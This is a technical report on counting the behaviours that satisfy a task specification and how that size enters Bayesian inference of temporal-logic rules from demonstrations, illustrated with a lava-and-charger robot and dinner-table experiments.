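# Measuring the size of a task specification by counting satisfying behaviours

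## Tasks as sets of behaviours

A task specification is a rule that divides an agent's possible behaviours into those that carry out a task and those that do not. For example, anyone with a complete record of where a robot went can check whether it followed the rule "reach a charging point without driving over lava". Engineers use specifications to verify software and hardware and to tell robots what to do. In some applications nobody writes the rule down, so a learning system has to infer it from demonstrations. Many rules usually fit the same demonstrations, and a common way to choose among them is to prefer rules that allow less. This requires a number for how much each rule allows, called the specification's size. For a small task, the size is a plain count of the behaviours that satisfy the rule, but for most tasks of practical interest, defining and computing it take work.

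### Behaviours and specifications

A behaviour is one complete run of an agent, written as a sequence of its states, its actions, or only the features that an observer records. The literature also calls a behaviour a "trace" or "trajectory", and *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) treats the three words as synonyms. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a behaviour of length τ as a sequence of τ state-action pairs, and a specification as any subset of the set of all such sequences.

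Under this definition, two rules that accept the same behaviours are the same specification, even if their wording differs. Logical operations become set operations. "Do A and B" is the intersection of two sets, "do A or B" is their union, and "do not do A" is everything outside A. The set of all behaviours is also a specification, written *true*, and every behaviour satisfies it.

The set of behaviours that satisfy a rule depends on the world as well as on the rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that moving the lava on a map changes which behaviours satisfy "avoid lava". A rule therefore has a size only in a particular setting.

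Much of the work on learning from demonstrations infers a numerical reward instead of a yes-or-no rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using a reward learned from demonstrations of recharging while avoiding lava. An agent maximising this reward behaved well on the original map, but when they removed one charging tile and kept the reward, the best-scoring path ran through the lava. A yes-or-no rule that forbids lava would still have excluded that path.

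### A robot with four steps

Suppose a robot takes four steps, and at each step it is on a charger, on lava or on a plain tile. We record only the kind of tile, and any kind may follow any other, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible behaviours.

A robot that never touches lava can step on a plain tile or a charger at each of the four steps, so 2⁴ = 16 behaviours avoid lava. Another 2⁴ = 16 behaviours use only plain tiles and lava and so never reach a charger, which leaves 81 − 16 = 65 that reach a charger at least once. Only one of the 16 lava-free behaviours never reaches a charger, because it stays on plain tiles at every step, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 behaviours satisfy both tasks.

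Avoiding lava is a much stricter requirement than reaching a charger. Of all behaviours, 80% satisfy "reach a charger" and 20% satisfy "avoid lava". Adding the lava rule to a task that already requires reaching a charger removes fifty behaviours, compared with one when the charger requirement is added to the lava rule.

### Writing rules in temporal logic

English will do for a robot with four steps. For longer tasks researchers usually turn to linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about sequences that Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, call it the de facto standard for systems that run over time. An LTL formula starts from basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is on lava". It joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬)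 and "if … then" (→), and it adds operators for time:

- G p, "always p": p holds at every step. G ¬lava is the rule with 16 behaviours.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds at some step. F charger is the rule with 65.
- X p, "next p": p holds one step later. X charger, read from the first step, requires a charger at the second and admits 27 behaviours.
- p U q, "p until q": q happens at some step, and p holds at every step before that. ¬lava U charger allows lava only after the robot has reached a charger, and it admits 40 behaviours.

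The rule that combines both requirements is G ¬lava ∧ F charger, with its 15.

LTL originally described runs that never end, so a finite behaviour needs a convention for its last step. In the version Neider and Roy set out, X p is false at the last step whatever p is, because no next step exists, and p U q is false if the behaviour ends before q happens. The choice of convention can change the count, as it does for the rule G(lava → X plain), which requires that whenever the robot is on lava, its next tile is plain. Under this convention, a behaviour that ends on lava breaks the rule, and 29 of the 81 behaviours comply. If lava were allowed at the last step, 41 would comply.

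In this report, the "size" of a rule always means the number of behaviours it admits. Neider and Roy use the word for the number of distinct subformulas in a formula, which is roughly how long the rule is to write. For example, the formula *true* is as short as a formula can be, but it admits all 81 behaviours.

### Inferring the task from demonstrations

Suppose someone steers the robot through three demonstrations, each of which reaches a charger and avoids lava. The task may have been to do both, only to reach a charger, only to avoid lava, or nothing in particular, since all four specifications fit the demonstrations.

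Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. For a specification φ and demonstrations D,

P(φ | D) = P(D | φ) · P(φ) / Σ P(D | φ′) · P(φ′),

where the sum runs over all the specifications under consideration. P(φ) is the prior, the plausibility of φ before anyone has seen a demonstration. P(D | φ) is the likelihood, the probability that a demonstrator whose task was φ would have produced exactly these demonstrations. The result, P(φ | D), is the posterior.

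The likelihood needs an assumption about how demonstrators choose. The simplest is that they pick each demonstration independently and uniformly at random from the behaviours that satisfy φ. Write |φ| for the number of those behaviours. One demonstration then has probability 1/|φ|, and n demonstrations have

P(D | φ) = (1/|φ|)ⁿ

if all of them satisfy φ, and zero otherwise. The consequence is the size principle, which Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, made part of a general Bayesian account of how learners generalise. Among specifications that fit the examples, a smaller one gives them higher likelihood, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples.

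For the three demonstrations, "both" has likelihood (1/15)³ and "reach a charger" has (1/65)³, a ratio of (65/15)³, or about 81 to 1. If the task were only to reach a charger, the demonstrator would be drawing from 65 behaviours, of which 50 touch lava. Three draws would all miss the lava only about once in 81 attempts, so three demonstrations that avoid it are evidence against the looser rule.

The table gives the posterior for all four candidates when each has a prior of one quarter and every demonstration satisfies all of them.

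| Specification | Size | No demonstrations | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 15 | 25% | 42% | 54% | 66% |
| Avoid lava | 16 | 25% | 40% | 45% | 34% |
| Reach a charger | 65 | 25% | 10% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| Anything goes | 81 | 25% | 8% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |

Three demonstrations all but eliminate the two large specifications. They hardly separate "both" from "avoid lava", because the sizes of these two differ by one behaviour and each demonstration shifts the odds by only 16 to 15. It would take about 68 demonstrations to favour "both" over "avoid lava" by 81 to 1, the odds that three produced against "reach a charger". A single demonstration that stayed on plain tiles throughout would rule out "both", which gives it probability zero.

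Size alone is not enough to choose a specification, however. Suppose the three demonstrations differ from one another, and consider the specification that admits exactly those three. Its likelihood is (1/3)³, which beats "both" by 125 to 1, yet it only lists the data. Avoiding such rules requires either a prior that makes them improbable or a restriction on which rules are candidates. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) uses a restriction, capping the length of the formula or the number of states in the automaton (a simple machine that reads a behaviour step by step and accepts or rejects it). Within the cap, it looks for a rule that covers the examples and whose set of behaviours contains no smaller candidate set that also covers them.

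### When the likelihood only checks for consistency

A likelihood that is 1 if a specification fits all the demonstrations and 0 if it does not requires no counting, but it cannot distinguish between specifications that fit. In the robot's case, all four candidates have likelihood 1 after three demonstrations and would still have it after three thousand. "Both" and "reach a charger" stay tied unless the prior separates them. No successful demonstration can rule out *true*, since every behaviour satisfies it, so a prior that favours short formulas will rank *true* first and keep it there.

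Roy and colleagues call learning from positive examples alone ill-posed because the most concise model that accepts every example is the one that accepts everything. They also cite Gold's 1967 result that no method can identify every automaton or every LTL rule exactly from positive examples, however many it receives. Under the size principle, *True* keeps some probability after any number of good demonstrations, but each one divides its odds relative to "both" by 81/15 = 5.4.

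Examples of failure would help too. One behaviour that touches lava and reaches a charger, labelled "wrong", would eliminate both *true* and "reach a charger". But such examples can be hard to collect. Roy and colleagues mention medical devices and self-driving cars, where collecting them could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians.

The tie also shows up in experiments. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) simulated an agent that had to visit four points in a fixed order while avoiding five threats, and tried to recover the task as an LTL formula. One of their two likelihoods, the consistency check with a small allowance for error, put much of the posterior on formulas that had a high prior and fitted every demonstration. These formulas tended to be simple and uninformative. The other likelihood was higher for more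 restrictive formulas and did better at recovering the full task.

Evidence from human learners is less clear. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people a few numbers under 100 that a hidden rule accepted and asked which others it would accept. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else, although "even numbers" also fits all four examples. There are 50 even numbers and six powers of two (2 to 64), so the likelihood ratio favours powers of two by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Across the experiment, a Bayesian model with the size principle accounted for 91% of the variance in people's judgements, while a version that only checked consistency accounted for 74%. But on a larger dataset of 255 example sets, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that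 the consistency-only version was slightly closer to human answers than their baseline model, with a divergence of 0.33 against 0.36, where 0 is a perfect match. The size principle follows from the assumption that demonstrators sample from the satisfying set, so it is only as reliable as that assumption is for a given demonstrator.

### Too many behaviours to list

A person can list 81 behaviours and check each one by hand, but at twenty steps the same robot has 3²⁰ behaviours, about 3.5 billion, and at a hundred steps about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The number grows even faster when each step records more detail. A grid of 64 tiles with four possible actions has 256 state-action pairs, which makes about 10²⁴ candidate sequences of length ten. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia faced this growth when they inferred tasks that depend on the agent's whole history, because the straightforward algorithm takes time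 exponential in the length of a demonstration. This problem is called the curse of history.

Size also matters more as behaviours get longer. With twenty steps, "reach a charger" admits 99.97% of all behaviours and is almost the same specification as *true*, while "both" admits about 0.03%. A single demonstration favours "both" over "reach a charger" by more than 3,000 to 1, compared with a little over 4 to 1 for four steps.

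The robot's task sizes have short formulas at any length n: 2ⁿ for avoiding lava, 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ for reaching a charger and 2ⁿ − 1 for both. The formulas are this simple because any tile may follow any other and neither requirement depends on order. The grid task of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also requires a robot that steps in water to cross a drying tile before it recharges. Whether the robot may recharge at step ten then depends on its first nine steps, so multiplying the options per step no longer gives the right count. If behaviours never end, as in LTL's original setting, infinitely many satisfy "reach a charger" and infinitely many satisfy both requirements, so the two sizes can't be compared by division as 65 and 15 can.

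## How size enters the likelihood of a demonstration

The factor 1/|φ| in the robot's likelihood came from assuming that the demonstrator always succeeds and is equally likely to choose any way of succeeding. Other assumptions give different likelihoods, including one in which size cancels out and another in which an occasional failure by the demonstrator doesn't rule out the true task.

### Strong and weak sampling

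Psychologists who study how people generalise distinguish two ways of choosing examples. Under strong sampling, someone draws examples at random from those that satisfy the rule. Under weak sampling, someone draws them without regard to the rule, then labels each by whether it satisfies the rule.

*Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) illustrates how sampling affects the likelihood with a scientist who wants to know which of twenty kinds of animal have a certain property. Five of the twenty are mammals, and the scientist considers two hypotheses: all twenty kinds have the property, or only the mammals do. Suppose the scientist picks one of the twenty at random, gets a lion, and finds that it has the property. Both hypotheses predict this result, so it favours neither. Now suppose a colleague has already tested every animal and put those with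 the property in a room, and the first animal the scientist happens to see there is a lion. The chance of seeing a lion first is 1 in 5 if only mammals have the property and 1 in 20 if all the animals do, so the sighting favours the smaller hypothesis by 4 to 1.

For the robot on its tiles, weak sampling would mean that the robot wanders at random and someone who knows the task marks each run as a success or a failure. A random run succeeds with probability |φ|/81, and a successful run is any particular successful behaviour with probability 1/|φ|. The product is 1/81 whatever φ is, so size does not affect the likelihood, leaving only the consistency check, on which all four candidate tasks tied.

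The two factors have opposite effects. A learner who is told that three random runs all succeeded, but does not see them, has good reason to prefer the larger set, because the chance of three successes is 52% if the task is only to reach a charger and 0.6% if it is also to avoid lava. Seeing that all three runs avoided lava and reached a charger favours the smaller set equally strongly.

The right assumption depends on how the data were produced. A demonstration in which a person steers a robot through a task is fairly close to strong sampling. A log of ordinary operation that an inspector later marks as acceptable is closer to weak sampling. If the logged machine never went near lava because its route happened to lie elsewhere, a learner applying the size principle would infer a ban on lava that nobody intended.

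### What people assume

Fernbach tested whether people's judgements depend on the kind of sampling by asking 41 students at Brown University to compare pairs of arguments. A pair might consist of an argument that raccoons have some biological property because lions, house cats and tigers have it, and an argument that raccoons have it because lions do. Under strong sampling, the size principle favours the argument based on lions alone, because three examples that are all cats suggest that only cats have the property.

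Fourteen students read a strong-sampling story, in which the examples came from random pages in a section of a book that listed only animals with the property. They preferred the one-animal argument 30% of the time and the three-animal argument 43% of the time. Thirteen students read a weak-sampling story and preferred the three-animal argument 73% of the time. The remaining fourteen read nothing about sampling and preferred it 66% of the time. The strong-sampling story moved people in the direction the Bayesian account predicts, but most still did not follow the size principle.

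Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, allow for a mixture. In their model each example is strongly sampled with probability θ and weakly sampled otherwise, so a behaviour that satisfies φ has likelihood

P(ξ | φ) = θ/|φ| + (1 − θ)/81

in the robot's case, where ξ stands for the behaviour. They showed 22 undergraduates a few values, such as temperatures at which a bacterium survives, and asked how likely the same was at other temperatures. Then they showed more values and asked again. If θ is above zero, people should become more doubtful about values outside the observed range as examples pile up within it. They did, but the average drop was only 2.3 percentage points, and in a second experiment with 20 people it was 3.0. Individuals varied widely. The values of θ that best fitted their answers ran from about 0 to 1. In the second experiment some participants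 read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit to eat, which implies strong sampling, and others that they had gathered the fruit more or less at random. The story made no detectable difference.

These experiments concern people who learn from examples, and people who demonstrate a task may well behave differently. Still, the mixture shows roughly how much the odds depend on the sampling assumption. With θ = 0.2, each good demonstration favours "both" over "reach a charger" by 1.8 to 1, compared with 4.3 to 1 under pure strong sampling, so it takes eight demonstrations to reach the odds that three gave before. Navarro and colleagues point out that any θ above zero leads to the same conclusion given enough examples.

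### A demonstrator who sometimes fails

Strong sampling and the mixture both give probability zero to any behaviour outside φ, so one slip by the demonstrator rules out the true task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derived a likelihood that tolerates slips.

They consider a demonstrator who satisfies φ at some rate s, say nine times in ten, in a world where actions may have random outcomes. Many probability distributions over behaviours have that success rate. They pick the one with maximum entropy, which is as spread out as the success rate and the workings of the world allow, because it assumes nothing further about the demonstrator. It has the form

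P(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) · exp(λ · φ(ξ)) / Z.

Here w(ξ) is the probability that the world responds as it does in ξ, given the actions in ξ. The term φ(ξ) is 1 if ξ satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. Two requirements determine the constants λ and Z: the satisfying behaviours must have total probability s, and all behaviours must have total probability 1.

Since φ(ξ) has only two possible values, the exponential does too. It equals e^λ for every behaviour that satisfies φ and 1 for every other. Write W for the sum of w(ξ) over the satisfying behaviours and V for the sum over the rest. The two requirements become

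e^λ · W / Z = s and V / Z = 1 − s.

A satisfying behaviour then has probability w(ξ) · s/W, and a violating one has probability w(ξ) · (1 − s)/V.

The last step brings in an agent that chooses every action uniformly at random. It produces the behaviour ξ with probability u(ξ) = w(ξ)/(W + V), and it satisfies φ with probability r = W/(W + V), the random-satisfaction probability. Substituting these gives

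P(ξ | φ) = u(ξ) · s/r if ξ satisfies φ,

P(ξ | φ) = u(ξ) · (1 − s)/(1 − r) if it does not.

The model scales the probabilities of the random agent's successful behaviours so that they sum to s, and those of its failures so that they sum to 1 − s. The factor u(ξ) is the same for every candidate specification, so it cancels when candidates are compared. The comparison then depends only on which demonstrations satisfy each candidate, its success rate, and its random-satisfaction probability.

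The number r measures the size of the specification as the fraction of behaviours that satisfy it, with each behaviour weighted by its probability under random actions. In the robot's tile world, all 81 behaviours are equally likely under random actions, so r is |φ|/81. If the demonstrator never fails, s is 1 and each satisfying behaviour has probability (1/81)/(|φ|/81) = 1/|φ|, which is strong sampling. If s equals r, the demonstrator does no better than chance and every behaviour has probability 1/81, so the likelihood doesn't depend on size, as under weak sampling.

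When actions have random outcomes, the formula raises the probability of lucky outcomes as well as good choices. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia later corrected this error with causal entropy. Uniformly random actions are also only one of several baselines a modeller could choose.

### Information gain over random actions

Suppose there are n independent demonstrations, of which k satisfy φ. Leaving out the factors that cancel, their log-likelihood is

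k · ln(s/r) + (n − k) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)).

Nobody usually knows the success rate in advance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate it separately for each candidate, as the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, so s = k/n. The log-likelihood then becomes n · D(s‖r), where

D(s‖r) = s · ln(s/r) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)).

This is the information gain, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities s and r. It is zero when s equals r and grows as the difference between them increases. A candidate therefore scores well if the demonstrations satisfy it much more often than random actions would. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a lead of one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

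The information gain alone cannot distinguish a task from its opposite. Suppose nine of ten demonstrations avoid lava and reach a charger. "Both" then has s = 0.9, the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, and r = 15/81, the probability that random actions satisfy it. The opposite rule, "touch lava or never reach a charger", has s = 0.1 and r = 66/81, and it gets exactly the same score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by assuming that the demonstrator is at least as good as random, so any candidate with s below r gets probability zero. This excludes the opposite rule, because its s is far below its r.

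The table continues this example. Nine of the ten demonstrations do both, and the tenth reaches a charger but touches lava on the way.

| Specification | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random-satisfaction probability | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 of 10 | 0.185 | 12.1 |
| Avoid lava | 9 of 10 | 0.198 | 11.6 |
| Reach a charger | 10 of 10 | 0.802 | 2.2 |
| Anything goes | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 |

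For "both", the sum is 10 × [0.9 ln(0.9/0.185) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.815)], or about 14.2 − 2.1. For "reach a charger", it is 10 × ln(1/0.802), or about 2.2. "Both" therefore leads by 9.9 nats, or odds of about 20,000 to 1, even though "reach a charger" fits every demonstration and "both" does not. Under strong sampling, the tenth demonstration would have reduced the likelihood of "both" to zero.

Even if only five of the ten demonstrations did both and all ten reached a charger, "both" would stay just ahead, by 2.5 nats to 2.2. With four, it would fall behind. The score tolerates this many failures because each candidate gets its own success rate, so a clumsy demonstrator with a strict task is treated as no less plausible beforehand than a perfect one with a loose task. Someone who knew that the demonstrator fails one time in a hundred could set s = 0.99 for every candidate. "Both" would then beat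 "reach a charger" if up to two of the ten demonstrations failed to do both, and lose if three did.

### Using subset relations to avoid counting

Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a candidate is quick, but computing r is slow, because in general it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. A practical search therefore has to compute r for as few candidates as possible.

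Suppose that every behaviour allowed by rule A is also allowed by rule B, and that the same demonstrations satisfy both. The two rules then have the same s, and r is no larger for A than for B. As r rises towards s, the information gain falls, and past s the better-than-random condition makes the score zero. So A scores at least as well as B, and nobody needs to know the size of either. (The lemma in the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the proof has it right.)

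In the noisy example, "both" is a subset of "avoid lava" and the same nine demonstrations satisfy each rule, so the search can drop "avoid lava". It can also drop "anything goes", because "reach a charger" is a subset of it and all ten demonstrations satisfy each rule. This leaves two sizes to compute instead of four. Both sizes are needed to compare the remaining rules, because "reach a charger" is larger than "both" but fits one more demonstration.

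The saving grows with the number of candidates. Suppose there are ten demonstrations and a thousand specifications, each containing the one before it. As the specifications get larger, the number of demonstrations that satisfy them never falls, and it has only eleven possible values, from zero to ten. For each value that occurs, a binary search finds the smallest specification satisfied by that many demonstrations. Only that specification's size needs to be computed, so the thousand specifications require at most eleven size computations.

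Usually some candidates contain others, but many pairs overlap without either containing the other, so candidates rarely form a single chain like this. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arrange them in a diagram with an arrow from each specification to the next larger ones that contain it, starting from *false*, which no behaviour satisfies. Their algorithm moves outward through the diagram level by level. At each candidate, it counts the satisfied demonstrations and compares this count with those of the candidates immediately below. If one of them has the same count, the algorithm skips the new candidate, because a smaller one already fits the same demonstrations. Otherwise it computes r and the score, and keeps the candidate if it is the best so far.

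### The gridworld experiment

The algorithm was tested on the grid with lava, water, drying tiles and chargers. The robot started with the rules that it should recharge and avoid lava. It had to infer from five demonstrations by a human operator that it must not recharge while wet.

The candidates came from a small grammar that combined the four tile colours with temporal operators, and each candidate also included the rule that the robot already knew. After the researchers removed trivially false candidates, 930 specifications remained. Some were odd, such as a rule that the robot should be wet before it enters lava. The researchers used a SAT solver, a program that decides whether anything satisfies a logical formula, to find out which candidates contain which. Candidate B contains candidate A if no behaviour satisfies A and violates B, and this yes-or-no check is usually easier than counting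 behaviours.

The search computed sizes for 172 of the 930 candidates, about 18%. Each computation made a rough estimate from random runs, then an exact count using a binary decision diagram, a compact encoding of a Boolean formula. Computations averaged 0.4 seconds each, and the whole search took about 95 seconds. The researchers report a speedup of about 5.5 times over brute force, close to the ratio of 930 candidates to 172 size computations. The search assumes that the diagram of subset relations has already been built. Building it can be slow, but it does not depend on the map, so it can be reused when the map changes.

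The top-scoring specification was exactly the missing rule. This shows that the search is feasible and that five demonstrations can be enough, but a single task with the right answer among the candidates can't show how often the method would go wrong.

### The case for the largest hypothesis

Michael Timothy Bennett gives the opposite advice, which is to choose the hypothesis that rules out the least among those that fit. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) treats a hypothesis as a set of commitments and defines its weakness as the number of ways to complete it. Completing a hypothesis means adding further commitments, or none, without contradiction, so a hypothesis that commits to less has more completions. *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (Bennett, 2025) summarises the view as "explanations should be no more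 specific than necessary".

The learner in this theory knows some situations and every correct decision for each. A hypothesis qualifies only if it permits exactly those decisions in those situations. A hypothesis that permits everything normally fails, because it would also permit wrong decisions. The learner then moves on to a larger task with new situations, and Bennett assumes that all possible tasks are equally likely. By the count in the 2023 proof, a hypothesis with m completions outside the known situations has 2^m possible extensions of the task, so the weakest qualifying hypothesis has the best chance of generalising.

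The argument's central assumption is easier to see in a later version, *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026), which renames weakness "freedom". It supposes that each new situation brings a demand, a non-empty set of outputs that the learner must be able to produce. With three possible outputs there are seven such sets, all equally likely. A hypothesis passes if it permits everything in the demanded set. One that permits a single output passes with probability 1/7, one that permits two passes with probability 3/7, and one that permits all three always passes. Over several situations these probabilities multiply, and the chance of passing every demand is exactly proportional to freedom.

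A demand of this kind can require an output but never forbid one, so a hypothesis is not penalised for permitting too much. If the hypothesis had to permit exactly the demanded set, each of the seven possible hypotheses would pass with probability 1/7, and the weakest would have no advantage. The 2023 definitions require an exact match in new situations, but the count in the proof only makes sense if extra permissions are harmless. Bennett reports that a 2025 thesis "repaired and restated" the result, and notes that the newer theorem is about compatibility with future requirements and does not establish exact correctness.

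In 2023 Bennett had a program learn four-bit binary addition and multiplication from some of the 16 possible cases, and compared the weakest qualifying hypothesis with the shortest. With ten addition examples, the weakest recovered the whole operation in 27% of trials and the shortest in 13%. With fourteen, the weakest did so in 68% and the shortest in 24%. This is evidence against preferring short hypotheses, but it doesn't test the size principle, because the comparison included no learner that preferred small sets. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) suggests why short hypotheses still often generalise: people and natural selection tend to produce languages in which weak, widely useful constraints have short expressions, so short hypotheses tend to be weak.

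In the 2026 paper, Bennett compared two ways of choosing among trained generative models, by freedom and by validation score. Choosing by freedom did better in 29 of 30 synthetic test worlds and raised the average success rate from 32% to 39%. All twelve possible outputs were valid in these tests, and the new cases required each equally often, so a model could do worse by leaving out an output but not by permitting too many.

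The disagreement is about whether the examples are random draws from everything that satisfies the task. If they are, and none of them involves touching lava, that is evidence against a rule that permits it. Bennett's examples are a complete record of what is correct in the situations seen so far. They carry no information about what is missing elsewhere, so every qualifying hypothesis fits them equally well, and the preference for weak ones comes entirely from the assumption about future tasks. A robot that learned its task by Bennett's rule would still permit itself to touch lava in new places, in case a later task required it. That is reasonable if forbidding a needed move is the only possible mistake, but in the recharging task touching lava is a mistake too.

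## Using the form of a formula as a stand-in for its size

Even with subset relations, the gridworld search had to compute many sizes. Estimating a formula's size from how it is written takes less computation, because it doesn't involve considering any behaviours. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a method, and Shah and colleagues later extended it to learn from failures as well. The true probability of a demonstration depends on how the world works and how the demonstrator behaves. A learner often knows neither, so Shah, Kamath and colleagues wanted a substitute that depends only on the formula.

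### One factor of two per clause

Every candidate is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause has one of three forms:

- G τ: a condition holds throughout, such as staying clear of a threat.
- π → F ω: if a subtask is available at the start, the agent eventually completes it.
- π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁): if the first subtask is available, the agent does not complete the second until it has completed the first.

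With N clauses, there are 2ᴺ combinations of true and false. Shah and colleagues have no information about which combinations are more likely, so they follow Laplace's classical account of probability and treat them all as equally likely. Only one combination makes every clause true, so they score the formula as if it admitted 1/2ᴺ of all behaviours. For a demonstration ξ that satisfies φ₁, the likelihood ratio between two candidates with N₁ and N₂ clauses is

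P(ξ | φ₁) / P(ξ | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂ if ξ also satisfies φ₂,

P(ξ | φ₁) / P(ξ | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / ε if ξ violates φ₂.

The constant ε allows for mistakes in the demonstrations. Each additional clause doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the formula, which imitates the size principle. The alternative likelihood does not depend on size. It is 1 − ε if the demonstration satisfies the formula and ε otherwise.

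In the final journal version, Shah and colleagues say that, for a near-perfect demonstrator, the clause count is identical to the maximum-entropy likelihood of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. That is true only if 1/2ᴺ equals the random-satisfaction probability. For this to hold in general, random actions must satisfy each clause half the time, independently of the others.

The four-step robot does not meet the first condition. The table compares the clause count with the true sizes and gives the posterior after three good demonstrations, assuming equal priors.

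| Specification | Clauses | Share by clause count | True share | Posterior by clause count | Posterior by true size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 25% | 19% | 79% | 54% |
| Avoid lava | 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Reach a charger | 1 | 50% | 80% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Anything goes | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0.3% |

The clause count ranks the right rule first, but it gives "avoid lava" and "reach a charger" the same score, although one is four times the size of the other. It also gives too much confidence to "both", because it counts the charger clause as halving a set when the clause removes only one behaviour in 16. The mismatch grows with longer behaviours, because the clause count stays at 50% while "reach a charger" comes to admit almost every behaviour.

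### Orderings

The second condition, independence, fails when a task fixes the order of its subtasks. If subtask 1 comes before 2 and 2 comes before 3, then 1 must come before 3. Shah and colleagues nevertheless write a clause for every pair, including non-adjacent ones. A fixed order of four subtasks therefore takes six clauses and scores 1/64, although 1 in 24 possible orders satisfies it. The scores differ because 40 of the 64 combinations of true and false are impossible, since they would order some subtasks in a cycle.

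| Subtasks in fixed order | Score with every pair | Score with neighbouring pairs only | True share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/64 | 1/8 | 1/24 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/16 | 1/120 |

These errors compound because likelihoods multiply across demonstrations. With five subtasks, the clause count makes each demonstration 1,024 times as likely under the fixed order as under no order, when the correct factor is 120. After ten demonstrations, the likelihood ratio is too large by a factor of about two billion. Listing only neighbouring pairs understates the ratio instead.

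Listing every pair is useful because the clauses are conditional. If subtask 2 is unavailable, the clause "2 before 3" no longer applies, and only a separate clause keeps 1 before 3. When all the subtasks are available, that clause excludes no further behaviours but still doubles the score.

The same thing can happen with any redundant clause. Adding "at some step, be on a tile other than lava" to "never touch lava and reach a charger" leaves the same 15 behaviours, and so the same specification, but three demonstrations now favour the new wording over the original by 8 to 1. Shah and colleagues' template limits this problem by drawing clauses from a fixed list and using each at most once. Some redundancy remains. The clause ¬ω₂ U ω₁ is false unless ω₁ happens, so it already requires the agent to complete subtask 1, and the separate clause "eventually complete subtask 1" adds nothing.

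### The comparison in the synthetic domain

The clause-count likelihood did better in the simulation with four points and five threats, and its posterior also narrowed to fewer formulas as demonstrations accumulated. The experiment's settings explain why. Each of the five threat clauses and four visiting clauses had a prior probability of 0.8. Under the size-blind likelihood, demonstrations that satisfy every clause do not change those probabilities, so once the order is settled, the full formula has a probability of 0.8⁹, or 13%, however many demonstrations follow. Under the clause count, each demonstration doubles the odds of each clause, and five demonstrations raise the full formula's probability to 93%.

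This is good evidence for some preference for stricter rules, but it barely tests whether the clause count measures strictness correctly. The prior in this comparison allowed only complete orderings of the four points, so every candidate had the same six ordering clauses. The factor of 64 therefore cancelled, and the error in it could not affect the result. The comparison measured success by the overlap between the inferred and true lists of clauses, so a method could earn credit for including visiting clauses that the ordering clauses already implied.

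### An extra rule at the dinner table

The same group also had six people set a dinner table a total of 71 times. The true specification had 12 clauses, which required avoiding the centrepiece, placing each of eight pieces if the meal called for it, and putting down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. The group tried two priors over orderings. Prior 2 shuffles the subtasks and cuts the sequence into separate chains, while prior 3 builds trees in which each subtask must come before everything below it. With prior 2, the true specification was always among the five most probable. With prior 3, the inferred formulas contained extra orderings, and after all 71 demonstrations the most probable formula still had one, which required the fork to go down before the spoon even though four demonstrations broke that rule.

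Under the settings Shah and colleagues published, prior 3 is less likely than prior 2 to add "fork before spoon" to the true rules, although they describe prior 3 as biased towards longer chains. Working through the two sampling procedures gives odds of about 2.6 to 1 against adding the rule under prior 2, and 10 to 1 against it under prior 3.

The clause count contributes much more. The true formula gains 12 doublings from each of 71 demonstrations, or 852 in total. The formula with the extra rule gains 13 from each of the 67 that satisfy it, or 871. That puts it ahead by 19 doublings, about 500,000 to 1, before any penalty for its four violations, so the result depends on ε. The researchers meant one violation to cancel four satisfying demonstrations, so the extra rule should have lost by a wide margin. But their expression for ε comes to about 103 for this task, which cannot be a probability.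 If that value is used directly in the likelihood ratio, the penalty for violations is small enough for the extra rule to win. If it was instead a penalty on the logarithm, as the stated aim suggests, the extra rule can only have come first because the random search over formulas missed a better one.

Such a miss is plausible. In the synthetic task with a fixed order of four points, prior 3 failed to recover the whole order from 30 demonstrations. The full formula contains every clause that the template allows, so under the clause count its likelihood is at least 2³⁰ (about a billion) times that of any other formula. That is enough to outweigh the prior, so an accurate calculation would have found the full order.

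How people demonstrate the task also matters. When a meal needs both a fork and a spoon, half of all placing orders put the fork first, so a factor of two is about right for this clause. People put the fork first in 67 of 71 demonstrations, probably out of habit. A learner that used exact sizes could make the same mistake, because habits violate the assumption of strong sampling.

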